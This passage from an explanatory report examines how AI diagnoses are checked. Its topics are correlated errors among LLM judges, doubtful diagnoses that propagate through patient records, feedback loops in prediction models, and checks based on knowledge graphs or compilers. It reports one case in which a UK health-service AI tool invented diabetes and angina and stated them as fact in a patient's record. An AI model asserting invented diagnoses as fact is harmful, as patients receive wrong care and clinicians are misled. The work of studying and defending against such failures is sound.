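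A rejection from the lenient check is more informative, since it lowers the probability that the diagnosis is right to 44%. But the check rejects only 8% of diagnoses.

Lu and colleagues used the same logic to compare checkers. They subtract the answering model's accuracy from the share of approved answers that are right, which gives 2 points for the lenient check and 18 for the strict one. In their experiments, models that solved problems better approved more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

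The lenient check resembles one that Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested in *Unanimously Wrong*. They ran a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, eight times on each MedQA question. It gave the same answer all eight times on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4%) were wrong. The system then searched medical texts for evidence against the answer, showed the model that evidence, and had it answer again.

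Depending on the experiment, this overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. Surviving the check would therefore raise a MedQA answer's chance of being right from about 87% to 88% or 89%. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without giving it the evidence changed none of the 746 answers.

A check can also provide no evidence of whether a text is correct. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical texts, one with an error and one without. The models located the relevant passage but gave both versions the same verdict. A checker that always does this passes correct and incorrect texts equally often, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

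Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this. If half the texts contain an error and a checker flags every text, it finds every error and half of its flags are correct. Its F1 score, which combines those two shares, is a respectable 0.67, although its verdicts carry no information. In the study, the models that ranked highest by F1 typically ranked lowest on a measure designed for the pairs.

### Why agreement can mislead

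A second check helps only if it adds new information. If passing one strict check raises the probability of a diagnosis from 70% to 88%, passing a second equally strict check raises it to 95% when their errors are independent. If the second check always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 88%, and a system that reports 95% has counted the same evidence twice.

Correlation between errors lies between these extremes. Suppose that two readers each err in a share p of cases, and that their errors have correlation ρ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they err on exactly the same cases. They are both wrong in

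p² + ρp(1 − p)

of cases. Two readers who each err 20% of the time are both wrong in 4% of cases if ρ is 0. If ρ is 0.6, they are both wrong in 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6%. When one of them is wrong, the other is then wrong 68% of the time instead of 20%.

Two readers can both be wrong and still give different answers. If one said Kaposi sarcoma and the other melanoma, a doctor would see from the disagreement that something was wrong. On a yes-or-no question, though, two wrong answers always match. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) therefore measures the correlation of errors separately from how often models that are wrong choose the same popular wrong answer.

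Suppose the two readers are each right 80% of the time and, when both are wrong, choose the same wrong diagnosis in half of the cases. When they agree, they are right 97% of the time if their errors are independent and 92% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. An agreed diagnosis is still more reliable than one from either reader alone, but the correlation more than doubles the risk that it is wrong.

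### How often models share errors

Different models choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice results, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched.

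Newer models show the same tendency. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two replies was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test set, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The models made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation. For these three judges, it is 1.41. This measures the independent information in the votes, and doesn't mean that 1.41 judges would be as accurate as these three.

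Using models from different companies did not make their errors more independent. Among the leading models, errors correlated at 0.42 on average between companies and 0.40 between three versions of Google's Gemini. Some cases are harder for every model, which alone would produce a correlation, but adjusting for how smaller models did on each case hardly changed the result on this test set.

A weak checker can add too many mistakes of its own, even when its errors are independent of the other models' errors. The errors of small open-weight models correlated at only 0.07 with those of the leading models, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

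Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often a whole group fails. If three readers each err 20% of the time, and each pair is wrong together in 4% of cases, all three could be wrong together in anywhere from 0% to 4% of cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models were all wrong on 5.2% of a set of mathematics questions, while a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. This result rests on only 17 questions, but it suggests that nearly all models get some questions wrong for a common reason.

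Some of these shared errors come from flawed test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found such flaws behind some near-unanimous wrong answers among 37 models. Tempting wrong options also contribute. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models and adjusted for how strongly each question's wrong options attracted models in general. The remaining agreement on wrong answers was modest, averaging about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. But a shared wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient whether the models have the same peculiar flaw or chose the same tempting option.

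The medical measurements are smaller but show the same pattern. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, put 200 radiology questions to four panels of three models. On average, all three models chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. Three independent readers who each erred 20% of the time would all be wrong on only 0.8% of questions, even counting cases where they chose different wrong options. Giving every model the same passages from a radiology reference site did not reduce the rate of shared wrong answers, which was then 6.5%.

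Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, tested five models from different companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 questions in English and Turkish. The models were right 97.7% of the time. Five questions received two or more wrong answers, and the wrong answers to each were identical. Five questions is a small sample, and two matching wrong answers could come from one model erring in both languages.

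*LiveMedBench* (2026), a clinical study, instead concludes that failures are mostly specific to each model. It compared the 100 cases on which each model scored worst and reports an average Jaccard similarity of 0.24, the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on either. But two lists with that similarity share about 39 cases, which is more than chance would produce if the full set had over about 260 cases. Low scores on the same case also don't necessarily mean the same wrong diagnosis, since models can fail in different ways and the scores covered completeness and communication as well as accuracy. To learn how well one model can check another's diagnoses, a hospital would have to compare their wrong answers on the same patients, as Amoei and colleagues recommend for doctors and models.

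## How an unchecked diagnosis returns through the medical record

Starting a new session removes a model's earlier answer from its context, but the answer stays in the patient's record if someone has saved it there. Suppose a model writes "possible angina" in a note. A later summary might shorten this to "angina", and the next model or doctor could take it for established history.

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a London case in which false diagnoses got into a patient's record. An otherwise healthy man in his mid-twenties had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Around that time, an AI tool at his doctor's practice produced a summary saying he had type 2 diabetes and "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". The summary gave the sender's address as "Health Hospital" in "Health City". The man later received an invitation to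 a diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the summary. A health service representative said a staff member had noticed the mistakes but accidentally saved the uncorrected version.

This case shows that a false entry can affect a patient's care even after someone has spotted it. It isn't an example of a tentative diagnosis being restated as certain, because the tool seems to have invented the diabetes and stated it as fact from the start.

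### How a label changed what doctors looked for

A diagnosis in the record can reinforce itself only if later readers act on it. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for this in 108,019 emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs.

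A triage nurse entered a brief reason for each visit before the doctor saw the patient, and mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits. The researchers compared these visits with the others, adjusting for the severity of heart failure, several risk factors for clots, and which doctor saw the patient.

| | Heart failure mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
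| Given a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The two groups had about the same rate of clots after 30 days, so the label was apparently unrelated to the risk of a clot. Doctors still tested for clots less often when the label was present. Ly and colleagues conclude that anchoring probably delayed some diagnoses.

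The evidence for delay is weaker than the size of the study suggests. Before adjustment, the rate of clots found during visits that mentioned heart failure was 0.05%, or about two patients. Nurses also didn't mention heart failure at random. Patients whose visits mentioned it tended to have more severe heart failure, and they may have told the doctor it was getting worse, which could have influenced the doctor more than the note did. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (2023), a reply to critics, Ly and Song agreed that controlled experiments would be useful.

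The label in this study was also true. A false diagnosis from a model could mislead doctors more, or they might notice that it doesn't fit the patient.

### What models do with a doubtful diagnosis

In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) ran a controlled experiment on models that read records containing AI-written text. They altered the records of 300 hospital admissions in two ways. The records came from MIMIC-III, a research collection that predates AI-written notes. Open-weight models then read the notes from each admission and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay.

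In one alteration, the researchers lengthened the records by inserting a model's summaries of the preceding notes at several points, until the summaries made up between 5% and 50% of the record. Other versions had the same amount of copied human text or boilerplate in the same places.

When AI summaries made up a quarter of the record, all seven models that read it wrote discharge summaries slightly less like the doctor's own than when the added text was copied from human notes. Their scores were 0.66 to 1.13 points lower on a 100-point measure of word overlap. When AI summaries made up half of the record, the main model, Gemma-4-26B, made about five more claims per summary, and the share of its claims supported by the doctor's summary fell by 3.5 percentage points.

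These effects are small, about half as large as the variation between repeated runs of the same model. When a model reworded the copied human notes, the results barely changed, so the harm came from the content of the AI summaries and not their style. Qwen3.8-27B, which had written the inserted summaries, was affected about as much as the main reader. Unlike Gemma 3 in the city-latitude experiment, it showed no sign of preferring its own answers, but its instructions didn't say that it had written the summaries.

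In the other alteration, a model reworded a passage from a note and added a condition that appeared nowhere else in the record, describing it as possible or not yet excluded. The comparison record had the same reworded passage without the condition. Liu and colleagues counted a diagnosis as carried forward if it appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in that of the comparison record. Some of the added conditions often occur alongside the patient's main illness ("related"), and others rarely do. The table also gives another model's rating of how accurately each reader summarised the original records.

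| Reader | Related diagnosis carried forward | Unrelated diagnosis carried forward | Rated accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

The two most accurate models carried forward more doubtful diagnoses than the others did. This may be because a thorough summary repeats more of what is in the notes, including possibilities that someone mentioned only once. If so, better models won't necessarily solve this problem.

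The models almost always kept the qualification. The highest rate at which any model stated an inserted diagnosis as confirmed was 0.6%, or one case in about 175. This is good evidence against the idea that a guess quickly becomes a fact when notes are summarised. But the instructions told the models to hedge each finding exactly as the notes did, and models without that instruction might drop the qualification more often.

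The usual measures of summary quality did not reveal the added diagnoses. Only two of 70 comparisons between summaries of altered and unaltered records showed a statistically significant difference, which is no more than would be expected by chance.

A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 of the insertions and judged only 14 to be overcalls, meaning possible diagnoses that the record doesn't support. Most of the other ten were reasonable given the rest of the record, so the rates in the table include some diagnoses that a doctor might have wanted to keep in mind.

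Gemma-4-26B carried forward seven of the 14 genuine overcalls, and the clinician thought five of these were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers had deliberately chosen a sample in which half of the diagnoses were carried forward, so seven out of 14 isn't an estimate of how often this happens. The findings do suggest that a false diagnosis can do harm even when the summary still calls it "possible".

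All of the AI-written text was made for the experiment, and the study covered only one round of reading and writing. In a real record, the original note stays in place and each summary that repeats the diagnosis adds another copy. Later readers would have more chances to pick it up, and might count the copies as separate evidence. Even if summaries rarely dropped the qualification, the losses could accumulate. For illustration, if 2% of repeated diagnoses lost it in each round, about 18% would have lost it after ten. Testing this would require letting the summaries build up over many rounds.

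### When a prediction changes the outcome

A slower feedback loop involves the patient's treatment. If doctors act on a prediction, they may change the outcome that researchers later use to judge whether the prediction was right.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, because of its side effects. It uses a model to predict who will survive for six months, and treats only those with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

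In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive for six months. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive that long with radiotherapy and 20% without it. When everyone receives radiotherapy, the model has a 60% chance of ranking a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. That chance rises to 71% when the hospital follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, so the model looks better even though more patients die.

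van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting with two groups of patients and a treatment that previously went to everyone or no one. They also prove that if the model's probabilities are accurate both before and after the hospital starts using it, then using it has made no difference to patients' outcomes.

Retraining can make the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't receive one and die. A new model trained on those deaths then gives similar patients a 0% chance of survival.

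Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated this loop with real intensive-care data. They assumed that patients who would otherwise have survived died whenever the model predicted they would. This is a worst case, since it assumes that no one ever overrules the model. They then retrained the model each year on the results. Its true accuracy declined, but the decline could be hard to see because the recorded outcomes increasingly matched the model's mistakes. The most effective remedy on these data was to exclude from retraining every patient the model had predicted would die.

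A correct warning can also look like a false alarm if it leads doctors to prevent the emergency. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied this effect in a Toronto hospital's system for warning that patients are deteriorating. They followed 100 consecutive alerts and used what they learned to simulate retraining. Each simulated retraining lowered a standard measure of accuracy by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time.

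All of these models predict outcomes rather than diagnose. The nearest diagnostic equivalent is in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022), which simulates a model that advises doctors to skip laboratory tests whose results it predicts with high confidence. If doctors always comply, no one finds out when those predictions are wrong. If they sometimes order the test anyway, researchers can give those results extra weight to make up for the skipped tests. For example, if doctors follow 80% of the advice, each result from the remaining 20% would count five times. The paper tests this correction only in simulation.

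Ly and colleagues' study of emergency visits suggests how such a loop could start in diagnosis. Doctors found clots about a third as often when the visit record mentioned heart failure as when it did not, although clot rates over 30 days were almost the same. A model trained only on diagnoses made during the visit could therefore learn that a mention of heart failure makes a clot less likely, and advise against testing. No one has shown this happening, but each step is plausible.

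The best way to find out whether a prediction model helps patients is to randomly assign some hospitals or wards to use it and others not to, as van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both recommend. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date before the results arrive.

### When AI-written records become training data

Developers also train models on medical records, so text that one model writes in them could affect the next model. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a model on real clinical text, had it write new text, and trained a fresh copy of the original model only on that. They did this for four generations.

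In radiology reports, the number of distinct words fell from 12,078 to about 200. Mentions of masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sample of reports the researchers examined. In another experiment, the models saw real chest X-rays throughout but learned to describe them from reports written by the previous generation of models. The share of reports with no abnormal findings despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

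The direction of these results is convincing, but some of the figures conflict. The paper says that the last X-ray model reported a collapsed lung in 95.2% of images and also classified 95.2% as normal. The text models were small, and one, GPT-2, dates from 2019. Hospitals are also unlikely to train a model on AI-written records alone.

Including a modest share of real text in the training data greatly reduced the model's decline. The researchers measured how poorly GPT-2 predicted real reports, using a score called perplexity (lower is better). Perplexity rose from about 5 to 211.5 after four generations without real text, but only to 8.2 when a quarter of the training reports were real and 6.2 when three-quarters were. Adding more AI-written reports instead raised it to 346.6.

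Selecting the AI-written reports that most resembled real ones, along with the more unusual real ones, helped less than the paper's abstract suggests. When a quarter of the reports were real, this selection raised the vocabulary of the generated reports from 43 words to 93, but the vocabulary had been in the thousands at the start.

### Marking, linking and expiring diagnoses

He, Xiang and colleagues call for permanent tags on AI-written text in medical records, a minimum share of human-written records in training data, and a clinician's sign-off on AI-written documents for patients. Their experiments tested only the second measure, by mixing real and AI-written data. That measure depends on the tags, because a developer can't guarantee a share of human-written records without knowing which records people wrote.

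Tags might also help a model that reads the record, as source labels did in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this. Repeating the documentation experiment with and without an "AI-written" label on the altered note would test it. The experiment should also measure how often the label leads a model to ignore a correct diagnosis.

Another safeguard is to link each statement to its source. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, describe this as the generally accepted way to deal with invented claims, but note that users seldom check the links. A link to an earlier note would also do little to expose a doubtful diagnosis, because the note does mention it. The link would have to lead to the laboratory result, scan or examination finding that supports the diagnosis. If there is none, the reader would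 at least see that the diagnosis began as a guess.

Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors the patient's symptoms rather than a diagnosis at the start, but they did not test this. A hospital could also remove a diagnosis such as "possible angina" from the list of current problems if no one confirms it within a set time. None of these studies tested that either, and because some diseases take months to confirm, a correct suspicion could disappear before the evidence arrives. It would be safer to review the entry when the time runs out than to delete it automatically.

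## Checking a diagnosis against a knowledge graph or fixed rules

A link from a diagnosis to a laboratory result helps only if someone checks that the result supports the diagnosis. A language model can do this, but it may repeat the mistake it is checking. Several research groups have therefore built checks that use medical knowledge from outside the model, which does not change when the model becomes more confident. Some use a knowledge graph, a database that joins diseases, symptoms and tests by labelled relations, such as "high blood pressure causes brain haemorrhage". Others use fixed rules, which a program applies in the same way every time.

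Shen and colleagues built RE-MCDF in response to self-reinforcing errors. The system combines a knowledge graph with several rounds of review by a language model.

### How RE-MCDF works

One language model plays all of the system's "experts", with different instructions for each. After the model summarises the record, the primary expert lists candidate diseases and the findings that support each. The laboratory expert then decides how much each type of finding, such as a symptom or a known disease, should count for this patient. These weights add up to 1. It also picks out the abnormal findings, and the system multiplies their weights by 1.5.

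Next, the system looks for diseases that the primary expert may have missed. It uses CPubMed-KG, a medical knowledge graph with 1.7 million entries and 3.9 million relations. The distance between a finding and a disease is the smallest number of relations that connect them. Each disease d gets the score

S(d) = α₁V(d) + α₂C(d), where α₁ + α₂ = 1.

C(d) is coverage, the total weight of the findings within three steps of the disease divided by the total weight of all findings. V(d) is closeness, the weighted average of 1/distance for the findings within three steps, so a finding two steps away counts half as much as a finding of equal weight one step away.

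In an invented example, an abnormal scan result has a weight of 0.825, an abnormal symptom 0.405 and a body part 0.09. One disease is one step from the scan result, two steps from the symptom and more than three from the body part. Its coverage is 1.23/1.32 = 0.93 and its closeness is (0.825 + 0.405/2)/1.23 = 0.84. If coverage and closeness count equally, the disease scores 0.88. The highest-scoring disease joins the list of candidates.

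The single-disease expert then gives each candidate an evidence score, F_evid, based on the summary, the abnormal findings and the disease's relations in the graph. Two other experts compare the candidates. One looks for pairs of diseases that supposedly can't occur together, such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes. The other looks for pairs that doctors easily confuse, either because the graph lists them as alternatives or because they share at least two core features. It compares the features both diseases share with those that only one has.

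An adjustment expert turns these comparisons into a logic score, F_logic, between 0 and 1. If two diseases exclude each other, it pushes the weaker one's score towards 0. If two diseases are easily confused, it lowers both scores. Every other disease should get 1. The system then calculates

H(d) = β₁F_evid(d) + β₂F_logic(d) + β₃Ω(d),

where Ω(d) measures how well the graph connects the disease to the findings, and the three β weights add up to 1.

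The last step compares each disease's name with ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. If s is the similarity between the name and the ICD-10 term, the final score is

φ(s) × [(1 − w)H(d) + Bs],

where w and B control how much the match counts. φ(s) is 1 if s reaches a threshold τ, and (s/τ)^γ if it doesn't. If the similarity is half the threshold and γ is 2, for example, φ(s) is one quarter.

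When candidate diagnoses conflict, for instance because two mutually exclusive diseases have similar scores, the system has the primary expert search the original record again for findings that distinguish them. This step is the most directly relevant to self-reinforcing error because it makes the model re-examine the patient's findings rather than only its own argument.

### A case that was right from the start

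Shen and colleagues illustrate the system with a 78-year-old woman who has a blood pressure of 180/120, dizziness, nausea and vomiting. A CT scan shows bleeding in the left side of her cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. The table gives the scores from the published case.

| Candidate | Evidence score | Logic score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intracerebral haemorrhage (bleeding in the brain) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.920 |
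| Hypertensive encephalopathy (brain dysfunction from very high blood pressure) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.839 |
| Cerebellar dysfunction | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.672 |
| Hypertension | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.407 |
| Cerebral infarction (stroke from a blocked artery) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.283 |
| Other headache causes | 0.10 | 0.10 | Not on final list |

The primary expert put haemorrhage first, as expected from the CT result in the record. Because this diagnosis was already right, the case can't show the system correcting a wrong one. The graph added hypertension to the list, which was useful but unsurprising given the patient's blood pressure.

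The system also identified haemorrhage and infarction as mutually exclusive and lowered infarction's logic score to 0. Shen and colleagues describe infarction as excluded, but it is still fifth on the final list, with a final score above its evidence score. This is possible because the system adds the logic score to other terms. Multiplying by the logic score would have removed infarction.

The published scores also don't follow the stated rule. Diseases outside any conflicting pair should have a logic score of 1, but in this case their logic scores equal their evidence scores. The language model that assigns these scores seems not to have applied the rule here.

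### How much the system improves diagnosis

Shen and colleagues tested RE-MCDF on two sets of neurology records. The 1,001 public records come from CMEMR, which Jia, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *medIKAL*, gathered from a Chinese medical website. These records average 2.75 confirmed diagnoses each. The other 1,024 records come from a single hospital and are almost five times as long, with about twice as many diagnoses. Three senior neurologists had removed hospital records with missing information, inconsistent documentation or too little diagnostic evidence. This screening made the reference diagnoses more reliable, but it probably also removed many of the cases in which a model is most likely to commit to a diagnosis too early.

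The researchers used two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, to compare RE-MCDF with simpler prompts and earlier systems. Among the earlier systems, MindMap, medIKAL and Graph-CoT combine one model with a knowledge graph, while MAGIC and KERAP combine a graph with several cooperating agents. The table gives F1 scores, which fall with both missed and false diagnoses, as percentages.

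| Method | Public, Qwen2.5 | Hospital, Qwen2.5 | Public, GLM-4 | Hospital, GLM-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 41.28 | 35.35 | – | – |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 38.40 | 33.90 | 40.37 | 36.55 |
| MindMap | 43.65 | 37.43 | 41.82 | 36.88 |
| medIKAL | 41.47 | 38.28 | 40.07 | 38.34 |
| Graph-CoT | 43.46 | 38.76 | 40.36 | 38.16 |
| MAGIC | 34.42 | 34.05 | 36.67 | 36.67 |
| KERAP | 36.81 | 35.01 | 37.47 | 37.28 |
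| RE-MCDF | 44.11 | 40.48 | 42.25 | 40.38 |

RE-MCDF scored highest in every column. With Qwen2.5, it gained 2.83 points over direct answering on the public records and 5.13 on the hospital records. If we pool the records, that means it found roughly 120 more of about 2,750 true diagnoses in the public set and roughly 300 more of about 5,600 in the hospital set.

Its lead over the best earlier system was about two points on the hospital records but less than half a point with either model on the public records. Without margins of error, it is hard to know whether the lead on the public records is more than chance.

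Adding agents did not by itself improve scores. MAGIC and KERAP scored below a single model reasoning step by step on the public records. With Qwen2.5, they also scored below direct answering on both datasets. The comparison may be unfair to MAGIC, which its developers designed for liver disease.

Results for these baselines also vary a lot between studies. When Jia and colleagues tested Graph-CoT on the full CMEMR collection with an older 7B Qwen model, it scored 28.8, well below the 35.5 that the same model scored by answering directly. In Shen and colleagues' test, Graph-CoT scored higher than direct answering. The studies used different records and models, but a reversal this large suggests that the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the competing systems.

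Accuracy was low even with RE-MCDF. On the hospital records, the Qwen2.5 version found 42% of the true diagnoses, and 61% of the diagnoses it proposed were wrong. The scoring was also fairly lenient, since it matched disease names to ICD-10 terms by approximate spelling with a similarity threshold of 0.5. RE-MCDF ranks candidates higher when their names resemble ICD-10 terms, so part of its gain could come from better naming. Shen and colleagues did not test the system without this name comparison.

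They also didn't test a large model, which might benefit less from the graph. Some older evidence suggests that the benefit doesn't disappear quickly as models grow. When Jia and colleagues ran medIKAL with Qwen models of 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, it improved on direct answering by 1.5, 1.1 and 1.3 points respectively. But those models are from 2024 or earlier, and today's leading models have far more medical knowledge.

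### Where the improvement comes from

Shen and colleagues tested the system with Qwen2.5, removing parts one at a time. The table shows the resulting F1 scores and how much each differs from the full system's score.

| Part removed | Public records | Change | Hospital records | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.11 | – | 40.48 | – |
| Laboratory expert | 41.70 | −2.41 | 37.73 | −2.75 |
| Knowledge graph | 42.20 | −1.91 | 38.34 | −2.14 |
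| Single-disease expert | 42.21 | −1.90 | 38.37 | −2.11 |
| Both experts that compare diseases | 43.72 | −0.39 | 38.54 | −1.94 |
| All of them (direct answer) | 41.28 | −2.83 | 35.35 | −5.13 |

All of RE-MCDF's experts are the same model, so the graph is its main independent part. Without the graph, RE-MCDF still scored 0.92 points higher than direct answering on the public records and 2.99 points higher on the hospital records, which is more than half of the full system's gain on the hospital records.

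The laboratory expert made the largest difference, although it weights the findings rather than checking diagnoses. On the public records, the losses from removing each part separately add up to 6.6 points, more than twice the total gain. The parts evidently depend on each other, so none of them accounts for a fixed share of the improvement.

The experts that look for conflicting or easily confused diseases added only 0.39 points on the public records. They added more on the hospital records, where patients have more diagnoses that could conflict. A manual review found that they resolved logical conflicts in 17.8% of the cases examined.

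None of these experiments removes the feedback step, so they can't show whether sending the model back to the record corrects a wrong first diagnosis. To test this, researchers could plant a wrong diagnosis at the top of the primary expert's list and run the system with and without feedback. They could also run the system with a scrambled graph. Any gain that remained would come from the extra review, not from the graph's medical knowledge.

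Another experiment varied how many diseases the graph added to the list. When it added one per record, the addition was a correct diagnosis in 44.0% of the public records, and was both correct and still on the final list in 36.8%, so the later experts seem to have discarded about one in six correct additions. On the hospital records, the figures were 44.7% and 32.4%, which suggests they discarded more than a quarter. Adding a second disease lowered the F1 score from 44.1 to 42.8 on the public records and from 40.5 to 40.2 on the hospital records. Shen and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant candidates diluting the experts' attention. Whatever the cause, the experts could not reliably tell which of the graph's suggestions were correct.

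Senior neurologists also judged samples of the reasoning from the hospital records, without knowing where it came from. They approved 97.6% of the judgements about easily confused diseases and 84.8% (39 of 46) of those about how diseases relate, such as which exclude each other, but rated only 74.2% of the adjustment expert's decisions as accurate. The system was better at recognising a relation between two diseases than at deciding how that relation should change their scores. The ratings cover only judgements the system made, so they don't measure how many conflicts it missed.

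### How independent the graph is

Nothing the language model writes can change the knowledge graph, but the model does influence what the system looks up in it. As Shen and colleagues define the search, it starts from the findings that the primary expert cited in support of its own candidates. If the primary expert overlooks a finding, the search may miss the disease that explains it. A separate program also extracts medical terms from the record, which could reduce this problem, but the paper's formulas don't show whether the search uses those terms.

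A short path through the graph is also weaker evidence than it looks. Dizziness and nausea can come from either a haemorrhage or an infarction, so a link to these symptoms doesn't help to distinguish the two. The score for added candidates has no likelihood ratio to reflect this. It also doesn't account for the kind of relation between two entries. If the graph lists haemorrhage and infarction as alternatives, a finding of haemorrhage is only a step or two from infarction, even though it is evidence against infarction.

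Jia and colleagues found related problems when they reviewed medIKAL's errors. The system could not reliably match numerical results to the right entry in the graph. For example, "EF 27%" (the heart pumps out only 27% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat) could match "EF value reduced", "EF value normal" or "EF value elevated". The system also tended to rank a general disease, such as anaemia, above the specific type that the patient had. This matters because treatment often depends on the subtype, as OncoRounds showed.

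RE-MCDF gives a disease the full logic score of 1 if the system finds no conflict or likely confusion with another candidate. A wrong diagnosis can therefore pass this part of the check because the graph contains too little about it. The score also penalizes a correct diagnosis that has a well-known look-alike.

Some of the rules may be wrong. Shen and colleagues classify an acute heart attack and an old one as mutually exclusive stages of a disease, but a patient who had a heart attack years ago can have another today. Both would belong on the list of diagnoses, but the system would lower the score of one.

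### A wrong diagnosis that fits the graph

The hardest errors for a graph to catch are wrong diagnoses that agree with established medical knowledge. *MedCoRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses 13 liver diseases using a knowledge graph and 38 clinical guidelines. The language model decides which paths through the graph are relevant to the patient. The system's F1 score was 79.1%, and it fell to 73.8% without the graph, 73.4% without the guidelines and 67.9% without either.

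Li and colleagues illustrate their system with the case of a 48-year-old woman with tiredness, itching and jaundice. The system diagnosed primary biliary cholangitis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the small bile ducts. The graph linked the disease to her itching and her raised level of the antibody IgM, and a guideline described a similar pattern. The explanation is coherent, and the system sensibly recommended an antibody test to confirm the diagnosis.

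In the full test, however, only 20.8% of the system's diagnoses of primary biliary cholangitis were right, consistent with 5 out of 24. The system looks up graph paths and guideline passages for every candidate diagnosis, so many of the wrong diagnoses probably came with similarly plausible support. The patient descriptions may also have been tidier than real notes, because a language model wrote them from hospital data.

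The Kaposi sarcoma case would be difficult for the same reason. HIV and Kaposi sarcoma often occur together, so a knowledge graph would contain short paths between them and give no reason to reject the pair. The graph might suggest lymphoma as an alternative, but choosing between the two diagnoses would require the man's treatment history.

*Cite What You Explore* (2026) describes a system in which the model states what evidence it expects before each step through a medical graph. A program first checks the result against fixed requirements, such as a minimum quality of evidence. The model then judges whether the evidence supports its hypothesis. If either check fails, the system discards that evidence and plans another route. Stating the expectation first should make it harder for the model to treat any result as confirmation, but the model still makes the final judgement about what the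 evidence means.

### Replacing the reviewing model with a program

Abioye, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *PathWISE*, criticise RE-MCDF and similar systems because the reviewer is a language model that can make the same mistake as the model it reviews. In their alternative, language models turn flowcharts for cancer referral in the UK's National Health Service into code. The code then goes through a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run and rejects code it can't process. The model has to fix any errors the compiler reports. A dictionary of approved medical codes also stops the model from inventing its own codes for the concepts the dictionary covers.

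The researchers converted five flowcharts with each of three combinations of Claude and Gemini models. All 15 programs compiled within two rounds, but the combinations translated only 48.9%, 37.4% and 6.0% of the flowchart boxes into code that passed an audit for clear, computable meaning. The programs could still compile because the system set any condition it could not translate to "false" and flagged it for human review.

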